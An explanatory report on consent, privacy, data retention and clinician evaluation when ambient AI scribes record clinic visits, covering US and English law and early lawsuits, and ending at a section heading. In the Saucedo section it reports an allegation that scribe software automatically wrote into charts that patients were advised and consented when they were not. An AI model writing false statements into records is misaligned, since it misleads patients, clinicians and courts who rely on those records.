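# Consent, privacy and clinician autonomy when AI tools analyse patient conversations in clinics

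## How a clinic conversation becomes recorded data

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. A microphone in the room picks up ordinary conversation, so nobody has to dictate. The software vendor usually processes the audio on servers outside the clinic. Before these tools, most clinicians typed notes during the visit or wrote them afterwards from memory and shorthand, and a few had a human scribe.

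AI scribes have spread quickly. Experts estimated in early 2026 that a third of providers had access to one, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system and early adopter, supplies scribes to more than 25,000 doctors, advanced practice providers and pharmacists. By May 2026, about 30 percent of US doctors were using one, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in Oman Observer. Even doctors who have a scribe leave it off for many visits. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, found that they used it in 59 percent of weekly visits on average.

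Clinics want scribes because paperwork takes up so much of a doctor's day, but the measured time savings are mostly modest. The UCSF physicians' documentation time fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour, in a before-and-after comparison of people who had chosen the tool. Of those surveyed, 86.5 percent thought they were saving time, but their estimates of how much did not correlate with the measured savings. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) reports that Kaiser's scribe saved more than 7,000 physicians nearly 16,000 hours over ten weeks, or under 14 minutes per physician per week. It also describes a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which documentation workload fell by 0.71 standard deviations, a moderate effect, though the studies were generally weak. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health system's best figures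 were 16.6 percent less after-hours work and charts closed 39 percent faster.

A recording made for the clinical note can also serve other purposes. This raises the questions of what else a patient has agreed to when she lets software help with the notes, and who controls what an employer, a vendor or a court can learn about the clinician from the recording.

### One visit, step by step

In a hypothetical ten-minute visit, a woman in her fifties sees her family doctor about headaches that began in the spring. She mentions in passing that her brother has lost his job and is drinking again. The doctor interrupts once to ask about her eyesight, examines her, and suggests a blood pressure check in two weeks.

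The doctor first asks the patient whether she minds the AI scribe. Some US states require everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording (all-party consent), while others require only one participant's agreement. Many clinics ask regardless. At UCSF, the physician asks the patient and anyone else in the room, then starts the app on a smartphone. If the patient mentions her brother while describing her headaches, the phone records both, though the brother hasn't agreed to anything. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* raises this problem about relatives and friends whom patients mention. The clinician is responsible for stopping the recording, and Microsoft warns nurses in its *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* that a recording they forget to stop will run for up to two hours.

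With Noteless, the product tested in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, the clinician recorded the whole conversation and the app sent it to the cloud at the end. Nabla processes the audio in short chunks and discards each one, so its servers never hold a complete recording. When a complete recording does exist, the vendor normally holds it, and patients and clinicians may be surprised by who can open it. According to iScribeHealth's *iScribe Website FAQ*, physicians, approved clinic staff and the vendor's own support and engineering teams have access, with the patient still identifiable. Microsoft lets selected employees access recordings or transcripts to resolve support tickets or to check clinical accuracy while improving its models. The nurse who made the recording, however, cannot play it back. UCSF Health declines to give patients copies because it does not count the recording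 as part of the official medical record.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, and a separate process called diarization works out who said what and labels each line "doctor" or "patient". The brother's words are transcribed too. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) says that a transcript good enough to judge care by also needs a time stamp on every turn and a published word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words against the words spoken. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025) says that managers cannot open a nurse's transcript and that the nurse can see it for 48 hours. Microsoft may keep it for 90 days.

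A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, then condenses the transcript into a draft note with the usual headings. It leaves out small talk and, ideally, any mention of the brother, but it can also leave out details that matter. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient blog's summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* essay by Goodman and Morgan, retells their hypothetical case of a man whose back pain feels like fire across his side and hurts to the touch. The draft note reduces this to "musculoskeletal back pain" and omits the clues to shingles without a rash. Drafts can also contain inventions, such as a referral the doctor never proposed.

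The doctor reads the draft, corrects the date of the blood pressure check and signs. The signed note enters the clinic's electronic health record and stays there. The patient and her care team can usually read it online, and it also supports billing and legal defence. It is the only copy of the conversation that clinics already kept, in some form, before AI scribes.

In the last step, which is optional and not needed for drafting a note, software can use the time stamps and speaker labels to compute measures of the conversation, such as talking time, interruptions and perhaps a rating of empathy. Suppose the visit contains 330 seconds of the doctor's speech, 210 seconds of the patient's and a minute of silence. The doctor's share of the talking is 330/540, or 61 percent. If diarization credits 30 seconds of the patient's story to the doctor, the share becomes 360/540, or 67 percent, and the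 doctor looks more domineering. The question about eyesight counts as an interruption if it began before the patient had finished, whether or not it was a good question. Whoever runs the analysis holds these numbers. They can easily outlast the audio because they take up almost no space and contain none of the patient's words, and a score already in a staff file remains there after the recording is deleted.

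### How long the copies last

Published retention periods range from no retention to six years. The table also draws on three sources not yet mentioned. UChicago Medicine's *AI in the exam room* and CPCMG's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)* come from providers that use the vendor Abridge, and *Data retention policy* comes from the vendor Commure. The 180-day figure for dictation comes from Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*.

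| Source | What it keeps, and for how long | Other access or reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla | No audio by default; transcripts and notes 14 days (adjustable), then 7 days in backups | Feedback that clinicians choose to send may include de-identified data |
| UChicago Medicine | Audio for a week at most, often less than a day | No secondary use |
| UCSF Health | Recordings up to 30 days | No research or training |
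| CPCMG | Audio and transcripts 30 days | Research and development on de-identified data, or with explicit consent |
| iScribeHealth | Recordings 30 days | Quality control on identifiable recordings |
| Microsoft | Audio and transcripts up to 90 days; dictation 180 days | Model improvement on de-identified or pseudonymised data |
| Commure | Audio, transcripts and notes 6 years | Legal and audit access, even after the user deletes the visit |

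Patients can learn little about how their data is handled from the vendor's name alone. UChicago Medicine and CPCMG both use Abridge, yet one keeps audio for a week at most and the other for a month. The periods can differ because, according to Abridge, its contracts with hospitals govern patient data and its public privacy policy does not apply. A patient who reads that policy online will therefore not find the terms that cover their recording.

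"Delete" also has more than one meaning. When a Commure user deletes a visit, it disappears from the user's screen but stays in encrypted storage until the six years are up. The Ottawa Hospital tells patients on its *Microsoft Dragon Copilot* page that identifiable data is kept for up to 90 days before it is destroyed or anonymized, so an anonymized version may remain after that. Microsoft tells nurses that audio is not kept after processing, but elsewhere in the same FAQ it says it keeps audio for up to 90 days. This probably means that users lose access immediately and the company does not, but a nurse could honestly give a patient either answer.

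Its statements on training are also hard to reconcile. The nurses' FAQ says that models learn only from anonymized data, while the general FAQ allows de-identified or pseudonymised data. De-identification means removing or altering details so that a recording or transcript no longer identifies a person. Pseudonymised data carries a code in place of a name, and someone holding the key can usually reverse it. That is a much weaker protection, and how well any of these methods work on speech is a separate question. Other vendors rule out training altogether. *The Standard for Security and Safety*, from the maker of Sunoh, states that the company does not train its product on patient data. According to the Oman Observer article, some health systems' contracts permit training on anonymized recordings, so whether a patient's recording may be used can depend on the clinic.

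There is no settled rule behind these numbers. Brandon Hill, a machine learning scientist interviewed by the orthopaedic surgeons' magazine AAOS Now, sees no legal requirement on how long such data should be kept. Commure cites data retention regulations as its reason for six years. *All about AI scribes*, by the law firm McDermott, advises providers to work out whether recordings count as part of the medical record under state law, which suggests that many have not. Official guidance in Britain leans towards deletion. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, NHS Scotland wants session data deleted automatically unless there is a legal or operational need for it.

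US hospitals mostly delete transcripts once the note is final, chiefly for fear of malpractice suits, according to IPCSG's account of Goodman and Morgan. They base this on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, not on a survey. They add that vendors who keep de-identified transcripts retain a resource the hospitals have discarded. Early deletion protects privacy, but once the audio is gone, nobody can check whether the transcript was right. As a compromise, Misrai and colleagues propose that clinics keep the audio for a short period with restricted access, then delete it permanently.

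### The uses of one recording

Using a recording for anything other than the recorded patient's care is secondary use. The primary use is writing the note, where the interests of patient and doctor differ a little. The patient wants the doctor's attention and an accurate record, while the doctor wants to spend less of the evening on notes but is responsible for every error in a note that software wrote. Some doctors also worry about losing the thinking that writing notes required. For that reason, Peter Schilling, a surgeon interviewed alongside Hill, rarely lets trainees use a scribe.

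Researchers could learn a great deal from transcripts, including whether diagnostic errors become more likely when clinicians interrupt more, a question in the blog's summary. Future patients would benefit from the answer. The woman with headaches might be glad to help, or she might not want strangers reading about her brother. Her doctor would also be a research subject, because the study would link that interruption to the later diagnosis.

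Training an AI scribe on recorded conversations gives the vendor a better product to sell. Patients provide data for this, usually without being paid or told about the particular use. Clinicians provide some too. Microsoft, for example, keeps users' voice patterns to improve its transcription of their speech. Patients and clinicians may benefit from a more accurate tool, particularly patients whose accents current speech recognition handles badly, but they lose some control over where their words go.

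Feedback to the clinician is different because it concerns the doctor's conduct. Audit and feedback means measuring what clinicians do and reporting the results to them so that they can improve. If only the doctor sees the 61 percent and uses it to talk less next time, the use is formative, and the doctor may become a better listener. Misrai and colleagues, who favour auditing transcripts, concede that a doctor who knows about the audit may start talking to satisfy it.

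Evaluative use puts the same 61 percent into decisions about pay, promotion, discipline or employment. Employers can fairly claim a duty to notice bad care, and patients have an interest in that too. But a diarization error could lose a doctor a bonus, and patients also have an interest in seeing a doctor who isn't performing for a score. Some managers already get a milder form of reporting. Microsoft's tool gives nurse managers a dashboard showing the number of recordings and the taps saved, but no access to transcripts. Recordings can also be used against patients. McDermott lists documenting a patient's aggressive behaviour among the reasons an institution might keep them.

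Misrai and colleagues would keep formative data separate from discipline. If an employer ever does use the data to discipline a clinician, they want the clinician to have due process, and they want the consent materials to state that this could happen. On that view, the woman with headaches should know before she consents that her visit might one day be used as evidence against her doctor.

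## Ethical arguments and legal rules on asking patients

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into four elements. The patient receives the relevant information (disclosure), takes it in (understanding), decides without undue pressure (free choice) and gives permission for something definite (authorisation). The idea developed around surgery and drugs, which doctor and patient have normally discussed before the patient consents. A request to record, by contrast, comes in the first seconds of a visit, from a doctor whose help the patient needs, and concerns something the patient didn't come in for.

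In *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, a commentary in the AMA Journal of Ethics, Gerke and Simon (2025) describe an invented patient called XY. Before the visit, XY declines the AI scribe on a form, wanting to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without being recorded. According to the form, refusing won't interfere with care. At the clinic, a medical assistant remarks that most patients consent, but can't say what happens when one doesn't. The doctor mentions now relying on the tool for notes and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and consents. When the doctor later asks if there is anything else, XY says no, so the doctor never hears about the drug use that XY suspects is causing new symptoms. Every step in the case is ordinary, but an invented case can't show how often this happens.

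### The four elements in the exam room

US courts generally require doctors to disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would weigh when deciding whether to have a treatment. Gerke and Simon conclude that this doctrine probably doesn't cover AI scribes, because drafting a note is neither a treatment nor a procedure and current tools play no part in the doctor's medical decisions. They think the ethical duty to disclose is likely wider, and that seems right. A woman who mentions her brother during a visit about headaches can reasonably care who will read about him, even though the answer has no bearing on her headaches. Doctors with no legal duty to explain the risks also have less reason to learn them. The risks also differ between patients, because a tool trained on too few accents makes more mistakes with some people than with others. A standard explanation can therefore be too reassuring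 for some patients.

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* describes a full disclosure as covering what the tool can and can't do, how the clinic protects the data and plans to use it, what the vendor is responsible for, and what limits apply if the patient later withdraws. That is too much to explain at the start of a ten-minute visit, so the paper recommends informing patients beforehand and again just before the clinician starts recording.

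A patient can understand a short explanation of an AI tool and still not know what she is agreeing to if her doctor doesn't know either. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, many physicians reported struggling with patients' questions about where the data goes, who can open it and what a breach would mean. This is unsurprising, since Microsoft's own published answers on how long it keeps audio are difficult to reconcile. Clinics may not have settled the answers either. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026) cites a Doximity survey of 3,151 physicians in which nearly half described their institution's AI policies as "still evolving".

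XY's case most clearly raises the problem of free choice. Gerke and Simon object to the doctor's question about a specific concern because it makes XY justify a refusal to the person about to provide care. XY might agree just to avoid looking difficult. Gerke and Simon expect this pressure to be greatest for patients with low health literacy, patients from cultures that emphasise deference to authority, and patients who can't see another doctor because of their insurance or lack of transport.

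Guidance differs on what doctors should tell patients about the consequences of refusing. The sample script in the California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) assures patients that saying no will not affect their care that day. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* instead tells clinicians to explain any likely effect, such as less time to interact or less structured notes. The English advice is more candid, and to someone in XY's position it would also sound more like a warning. The two approaches mostly stop conflicting if refusing really has no downside for the patient. For that reason, Gerke and Simon's advice to set up an alternative way of working for patients who decline probably does more for free choice than any wording. NHS England similarly wants clinicians to be ready to write their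 own summaries.

If a doctor describes a tool that drafts notes and the patient agrees, the patient has authorised only that use. Gerke and Simon cite *US v Hollern*, in which a chiropractor was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act. The patients had signed forms allowing recording for medical purposes, but the chiropractor used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment.

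A patient also can't know at the start of a visit everything she will say. The primary care study describes patients who asked to have the scribe turned off partway through, or who hesitated when the conversation turned to mental or sexual health. It suggests treating consent as a negotiation that continues throughout the visit, with a visible pause control and a clear sign that recording is on. Pausing doesn't remove what has already been recorded. McDermott advises providers to decide in advance whether they will keep a recording after someone withdraws, so a patient who asks to stop may also need to ask for the recording to be deleted.

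### Asking every time, or telling patients and letting them refuse

The two competing models of consent are opt-in, where the clinician needs an explicit yes before each recording, and opt-out, where the clinician tells the patient about the AI scribe and goes ahead unless she objects.

The main argument for requiring explicit consent is that a dependent patient who stays silent may be content, or may not have realised that she could object. Asking each time also allows for changes in what patients are willing to have recorded. Someone happy to have a conversation about a sore knee recorded in March may not want one about a miscarriage recorded in June. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation* favours opting in, and suggests that clinics consider partial consent, so that a patient could accept a scribe for routine visits and refuse it for mental health assessments. *Patient Attitudes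 Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* likewise concludes that clinics should seek several specific consents and renew them.

The best argument for notifying patients about an AI scribe, rather than asking their permission, is that patients who seek care already expect doctors to keep a record. Doctors have never asked permission to take notes, and on this view a scribe is a new way of making that record. Constant asking may also train people to say yes without listening, as website cookie banners have.

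Saving time is a fairly weak argument for telling patients about an AI tool instead of asking for their consent, because telling them takes almost as long. If each request takes half a minute, a doctor who asks 28 patients a week spends 14 minutes, about as much as Kaiser's scribe saved its average physician. At the rate measured at UCSF, nearly five minutes saved per clinic hour, the time saved would easily cover the requests. Giving notice instead would save much time only if clinics stopped informing patients individually. NHS England expects that this may become acceptable for patients who already know the technology, but for now it wants clinicians to inform everyone at the start of the session.

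The comparison with note-taking works fairly well for the note itself but badly for the recording, which includes the remark about the brother, is stored on a vendor's servers and can be used later to score the doctor. A patient who expects her doctor to take notes has no particular reason to expect any of this.

Neither model would have protected XY, who had refused in writing before arriving, because the failure was in how the clinic handled the refusal. NHS England allows clinicians to discuss a patient's concerns and try to resolve them before respecting the decision, and XY's doctor could claim to have been doing that. A clinic worried about pressure on patients might do better to have staff accept a refusal without asking for reasons.

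Gerke and Simon's recommendations accept that the scribe may be the default. They propose an alternative workflow and a short video on the benefits, the privacy and security risks and what the hospital is doing about them, with staff available afterwards for questions. Doctors could explain that they check each note before filing it. Patients should be able to read the notes in an online portal that explains simply how to get a record corrected, without being made to feel responsible for catching errors. Hospitals should also compare the time doctors spend with patients and on paperwork before and after adopting the tool, because patients hear a promise of more attention when they agree to its use. These proposals are sensible, but they come from reasoning about a case rather than a trial of different ways of asking. They also concentrate on the note, and none would tell a patient that her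 visit might be used in assessing her doctor.

### Who may press record in the United States

In the United States, recording laws largely determine whether the clinician may capture the conversation. HIPAA, the federal law on how health providers and their contractors use identifiable health information, largely governs what the clinic may then do with it.

Federal wiretap law generally lets people record a conversation they take part in, unless they do so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. In New York, a one-party state, eavesdropping is a crime only when nobody in the conversation has agreed to the recording, as CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2025) explains. The doctor's agreement is therefore enough. States can be stricter. Maryland requires everyone's consent where people reasonably expect privacy, and Mid-Atlantic Health Law Topics treats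 a medical appointment as an obvious example.

Sources disagree on how many states have all-party rules. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* counts 11 as of 2026, Recording Law (2026) lists 13, and McDermott gives "more than a dozen". Adding every state with mixed rules brings the total to about 16. Most of the disagreement comes from states that don't fit a single label. Connecticut, which is on the list of 13, requires everyone's consent for recording telephone calls under a civil statute but only one party's for a conversation in person. Oregon requires only one party's consent on the telephone, but everyone must know about the recording when the conversation is face to face. Michigan's statute reads like an all-party rule, but a state appeals court decided that participants may record their own conversations. A clinic in one of these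 states has to look up the rule for each kind of visit, because a video appointment may fall under a different rule from the same appointment in the office.

California is the clearest example of a state requiring explicit consent, at least as the California Telehealth Resource Center interprets its law. Under the center's guide, clinicians need explicit consent from everyone present at every visit. Verbal consent is enough if the clinician notes it in the chart, but a sign on the wall is not. If anyone withdraws consent, recording must stop immediately. The guide is educational material, not legal advice, so a court might require somewhat less.

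A few states have begun to write rules specifically for AI scribes, and these have tended to require notice rather than consent. As introduced, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026) required the patient's verbal consent and provided an opt-out, but the version that passed, *Act No. 649* (2026), requires only that the professional tell the patient aloud before recording anything that AI will transcribe. According to the legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), licensing boards can discipline professionals who don't, but patients can't sue them without showing gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* still advises clinics to plan for patients who object, since the act gives no procedure for them.

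Rhode Island's rule, also from 2026, is a single sentence, which Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes in full. It requires providers who use AI to document visits to notify patients of that use and check the documentation afterwards. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), Senator Pamela Lauria states that patients will also have the option to opt out, but the rule contains no such right. A patient who reads the announcement could easily believe the law entitles her to opt out, when in fact that depends on her clinic. Data Protection Report interprets the notice duty as covering only documentation, so a clinic would not have to tell patients about AI that reads X-rays. By the same reasoning, it would not have to tell them about software that scores the doctor.

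Other AI disclosure laws mostly do not cover AI scribes. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages that AI writes to patients, but Gerke and Simon note that the disclaimer is not required once a doctor has reviewed the message. According to Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026), Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in diagnosis or treatment. That rule probably does not cover a tool that only drafts the note.

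### What HIPAA permits once the recording exists

PYMNTS notes that HIPAA has no specific notice rule for AI scribes. Its general rules cover clinicians, hospitals, insurers and contractors such as scribe vendors, which it classes as "business associates". According to D3Rx's *HIPAA Treatment, Payment, and Operations (45 CFR 164.506)*, these organisations may use identifiable information for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without the patient's written authorisation, though limits and notice requirements still apply.

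Much therefore depends on what "operations" means. *§ 164.501 Definitions*, in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, includes "evaluating practitioner and provider performance" in the second paragraph of its definition. A recording of a visit is identifiable health information, but a clinic that holds it lawfully can use it to score the doctor without the patient's authorisation, because evaluating performance is an operation. The clinic may even be able to share the recording, since guidance from HHS, the US health department, lists evaluating providers' performance among the purposes for which one covered organisation can disclose patient information to another without consent.

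The same paragraph of the definition covers training programmes in which practitioners improve their skills, so HIPAA's rules on patient authorisation are the same for formative and evaluative use. They apply equally whether a doctor privately sees that she did 61 percent of the talking or a manager uses that figure to set her bonus. The difference matters a great deal to the doctor, but her protection has to come from employment law, her contract or her employer's policy.

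Regulators last amended this section in 2013, when reviewers would mostly have been reading charts. The permission it gives now extends to everything said in the room. For operations, HIPAA still allows an organisation to use only the minimum information necessary. A manager who wants talking-time figures hardly needs the audio or the sentence about the brother, but a reviewer judging empathy could make a better case for listening to the conversation.

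Quality improvement counts as an operation rather than research only if producing generalisable knowledge isn't the main aim of any resulting study. A hospital can count its own doctors' interruptions and relate them to missed diagnoses to run a better clinic. If it does the same analysis mainly to learn something about medicine in general, even with the same software and the same patients' words, it is doing research and needs the patients' authorisation or a review board's waiver.

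Using recordings to train a vendor's product is harder to classify. HIPAA's definition of health care operations covers activities "of the covered entity", meaning the clinic or hospital, and improving a vendor's commercial product is not obviously one of those. But the definition also includes creating de-identified information. A clinic can therefore de-identify its recordings without asking patients, or let the vendor do it under their contract, and HIPAA doesn't restrict what happens to the de-identified data. Gerke and Simon consider this a serious gap because combining the data with other datasets can make it relatively easy to re-identify patients.

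HIPAA gives patients a right to see and request changes to certain records, but it's unclear whether these include a scribe's recording. McDermott says this depends on how the clinic uses the recording, and a doctor who puts off finishing the note may make the transcript part of the record by default.

HIPAA does not override stricter state rules. A California clinic that records a visit without asking the people in the room breaks the state's recording law, even if it complies with HIPAA. In New York, neither the recording law nor HIPAA requires the doctor to ask, or even to mention the recording at the time, so whether a patient is asked or told depends on the doctor's ethics and the clinic's policy.

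### England and the GDPR

English clinics must satisfy both the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European Union's data protection regulation, and the common-law duty of confidentiality. The UK GDPR requires a lawful basis for any use of personal data, and a further condition for sensitive data such as health information. Consent is one possible basis, but for AI scribes used in a patient's own care, NHS England points to "public task" under Article 6(1)(e) and the provision of health and care under Article 9(2)(h). NHS England considers implied consent sufficient under the duty of confidentiality, so clinicians don't need explicit consent. They must still tell patients about the tool at the start of the session, and they can't use it if the patient says no.

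A patient can formally object to the processing of her data under the UK GDPR, but the organisation can override her objection if it has compelling grounds. If she dissents under the common law, the organisation can't override her refusal of future recording. Dissent doesn't undo a recording already made on the basis of implied consent, though she can still object to its continued storage.

The GDPR is strict on privacy but relies little on consent. One reason, given in its recitals, is that consent should not be relied on where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority. Gerke and Simon start from a similar imbalance and conclude that doctors should ask more carefully. European law instead limits what the organisation may do, whatever the patient says. Clinics in EU countries work with the same numbered articles, although a private practice would normally need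 a basis other than public task, and national health laws add their own requirements.

Those limits are tighter than HIPAA's limits on vendors. NHS England tells organisations to ensure that suppliers don't use patient data beyond the individual's care. Its guidance doesn't cover research or the training of new AI products, which have different requirements. Patients also have a right to copies of the audio and transcript while they exist, and requesting them pauses deletion. UCSF Health, by contrast, declines to hand over recordings.

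| Place | Before recording, the clinician must | If the patient says no |
|---|---|---|
| California, Maryland | Get consent from everyone in the conversation | Recording is unlawful |
| New York | Do nothing more, if the clinician agrees to the recording | The recording law doesn't prevent it |
| Louisiana | Tell the patient aloud | No rule in the 2026 act |
| Rhode Island | Notify the patient (the act sets no wording) | No rule in the 2026 act, though its sponsor describes an opt-out |
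| England | Tell the patient at the start of the session | The clinician can't use the scribe |

### Companions, children and patients who can't decide

All-party consent laws protect everyone who takes part in the conversation, so a husband who sits in on the visit or a daughter who joins by video must also agree. McDermott warns that during remote visits some tools keep recording after a participant has muted the call or hung up, and people who think they are speaking privately need to know that.

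People who are discussed but not present get much less protection. The brother of the woman with headaches took no part in the conversation, so his consent is not required even in California. NHS England asks clinicians to judge, as they would with handwritten notes, whether information about someone else belongs in the record, and to delete it from the draft if it doesn't. The information about him still remains in the transcript until someone deletes the transcript.

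Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, point out that when the patient is a child, the relationship between child, parent and clinician complicates privacy, the child's own agreement and the question of who speaks for whom. For example, a mother may be happy to have her fifteen-year-old son's visit recorded, but he may want to ask about sex once she has left the room, and he has more at stake than she does in whether the recording is still running. Asking him again at that point whether he agrees to be recorded would be a simple safeguard.

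For adults who lack the capacity to decide, NHS England asks clinicians to check first whether anyone has legal authority to accept or refuse on the patient's behalf, and then whether the patient has objected to this or a similar technology before. If neither applies, the clinician acts in the patient's best interests. These checks are manageable in a scheduled appointment but much harder on a ward, where rounds move quickly through many patients and leave little time to look for a relative with legal authority. In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten junior doctors after simulated orthopaedic ward rounds, and the doctors named patients without capacity among the difficulties they foresaw. Ursin and Salloch observe that in emergencies, even patients who normally have capacity may be too distressed or disoriented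 for their agreement to mean much.

The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that recording is becoming more common in mental health care and worries both patients and practitioners. This field has also drawn the most specific rules. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a Maine law that requires consent before ambient listening in mental health care. McDermott says Illinois's AI law may affect even basic scribes in this field, and Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) lists a separate Rhode Island act on AI in mental health care.

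HIPAA gives extra protection to "psychotherapy notes", which a clinic generally can't use to evaluate staff by classing the evaluation as health care operations. The definition covers notes in any medium in which a mental health professional documents or analyses a private counselling conversation, but only if they are kept separate from the rest of the medical record. An AI scribe's draft that goes straight into the ordinary chart would not qualify. Whether a separately stored transcript would is less clear, because the definition is written for notes made by a professional. A therapist who switches from a private notebook to a scribe could therefore end this protection for the patient without either of them noticing. Some clinicians avoid the problem by leaving the tool off, which NHS England expressly allows for highly sensitive conversations.

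### One recording, reused twice

Suppose the woman with headaches lives in California, and she and the husband who drove her both say yes to the Telehealth Resource Center's script, which describes an AI tool that records the conversation to draft a note. This part is legally and ethically straightforward because their consent satisfies the recording law, the vendor works under contract as the clinic's business associate, and the doctor checks and signs the note.

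Three weeks later the clinic runs the transcript through software that computes the doctor's share of the talking. HIPAA permits this as a health care operation, whether the result goes only to the doctor or also to a manager. California's recording law poses more of a problem. The couple agreed to a recording to draft a note, and the script adds that the recording "is not used for your care beyond documentation". Read literally, that wording allows the clinic to score the doctor, because scoring isn't part of the patient's care. But almost anyone hearing it would take it as a promise that the recording has no other use. After *Hollern*, relying on the literal reading is risky, especially if the clinic already planned the scoring when it asked for consent. Whatever a court decided, the patient never authorised the reuse in the ethical sense, because nobody described it to her.

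If a vendor wants to use a patient's recording to improve its product and the recording still identifies her, it would probably need her written authorisation, because this use would mainly benefit the vendor rather than the clinic. If the vendor first de-identifies the recording under a contract that allows this, HIPAA does not require her permission, though she might object almost as much. *Beyond human ears* argues that people who share information to get help with a health problem may not expect it to train commercial AI, and that reuse without consent could reduce trust, particularly in communities that medicine has exploited before.

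If the visit took place in New York, the doctor would not need to ask at the start, and HIPAA would apply in the same way. In England, if she used NHS England's suggested wording, she would have told the patient that the recording would be deleted after the notes were checked. Keeping it for staff feedback or for training the supplier's AI would break that promise. Staff feedback would also need its own legal justification, because the implied consent covers only individual care. The supplier should not train on the recording under that arrangement.

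A clinic that wants all three uses could ask about each separately. The doctor might ask to record the visit for the note, then ask whether the clinic may also use the recording to help doctors communicate better, and whether the vendor may use a version without the patient's name to improve its software. The patient could refuse either of the extra uses and still have the visit recorded for the note. If a manager might see the doctor's results, the doctor should say so when making the second request. The extra questions would take perhaps twenty seconds, or no time in the visit if the clinic put them on a form beforehand. The clinic and the vendor would also have to label each recording with the patient's permissions and keep the labels on every copy. If their systems can't do that, offering the choice would be misleading, and the clinic should use recordings only for the note.

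## Lawsuits and court rulings over recorded visits

Patients began suing US health systems over AI scribes in late 2025. Four lawsuits, two in California and one each in Pennsylvania and Ohio, accuse providers of recording visits without valid consent, and all four involve the vendor Abridge. None had produced a published ruling by early December 2026, so nearly everything the patients describe is still an allegation. In a fifth case, in Washington State, the patient wanted a copy of the recording, and a judge ruled that she had no right to it.

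### Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

In July 2025 Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that had started using Abridge in April. He says nobody told him that the software was recording the visit. He found out from his medical notes, according to de Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025). He alleges that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, confirmed the recording and told him the file could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. He sued Sharp in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November.

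Saucedo's most troubling allegation is that Abridge automatically inserted statements into the chart that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even though nobody had asked him. California clinics rely on such chart entries as their record of spoken consent. If software adds the same sentence to every note, nobody can later tell which patients agreed and which were never asked. The doctor may have asked and Saucedo may have forgotten. But a clinician was supposed to read the note before signing it, so if the statement was false, that check failed too.

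Saucedo's side estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients during the rollout. That estimate covers all recorded patients, including any who were asked first, and some Sharp doctors may have asked every time.

The suit relies on California's all-party recording law and its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. Saucedo's lawyers argue that the second law required written authorisation before Sharp sent identifiable medical information to an outside company. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports a further allegation that Abridge keeps the recordings to improve its AI. If the recordings are deleted after a month, Abridge could do this only by using them before then or keeping an altered copy.

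Saucedo wants damages, corrected medical records and an order stopping Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. He hasn't named a sum, but Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* that the suit cites $5,000 per violation under state law. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million.

Sharp told Sisson that patient privacy was a top priority and that it couldn't comment on pending litigation, so it hasn't publicly answered the claim about the charts. *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the case as a proposed class action and one of the first of its kind.

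Abridge tells clinicians to follow their employer's consent rules. It suggests they describe "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and ask whether that is okay. The script doesn't mention that a company in Pittsburgh receives the audio. To learn more, a patient would have to read her provider's privacy notice. Sisson found that the notice on Sharp's website was dated 14 April 2003, the day most providers first had to comply with HIPAA's privacy rule.

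Other San Diego providers told Sisson that they ask for permission. UC San Diego Health requires written consent once a year and verbal consent from everyone in the room at each visit. The yearly signature wouldn't prove that the doctor asked on a given day, but note-writing software couldn't produce that signature.

### Whether the vendor is a tool, a participant or an eavesdropper

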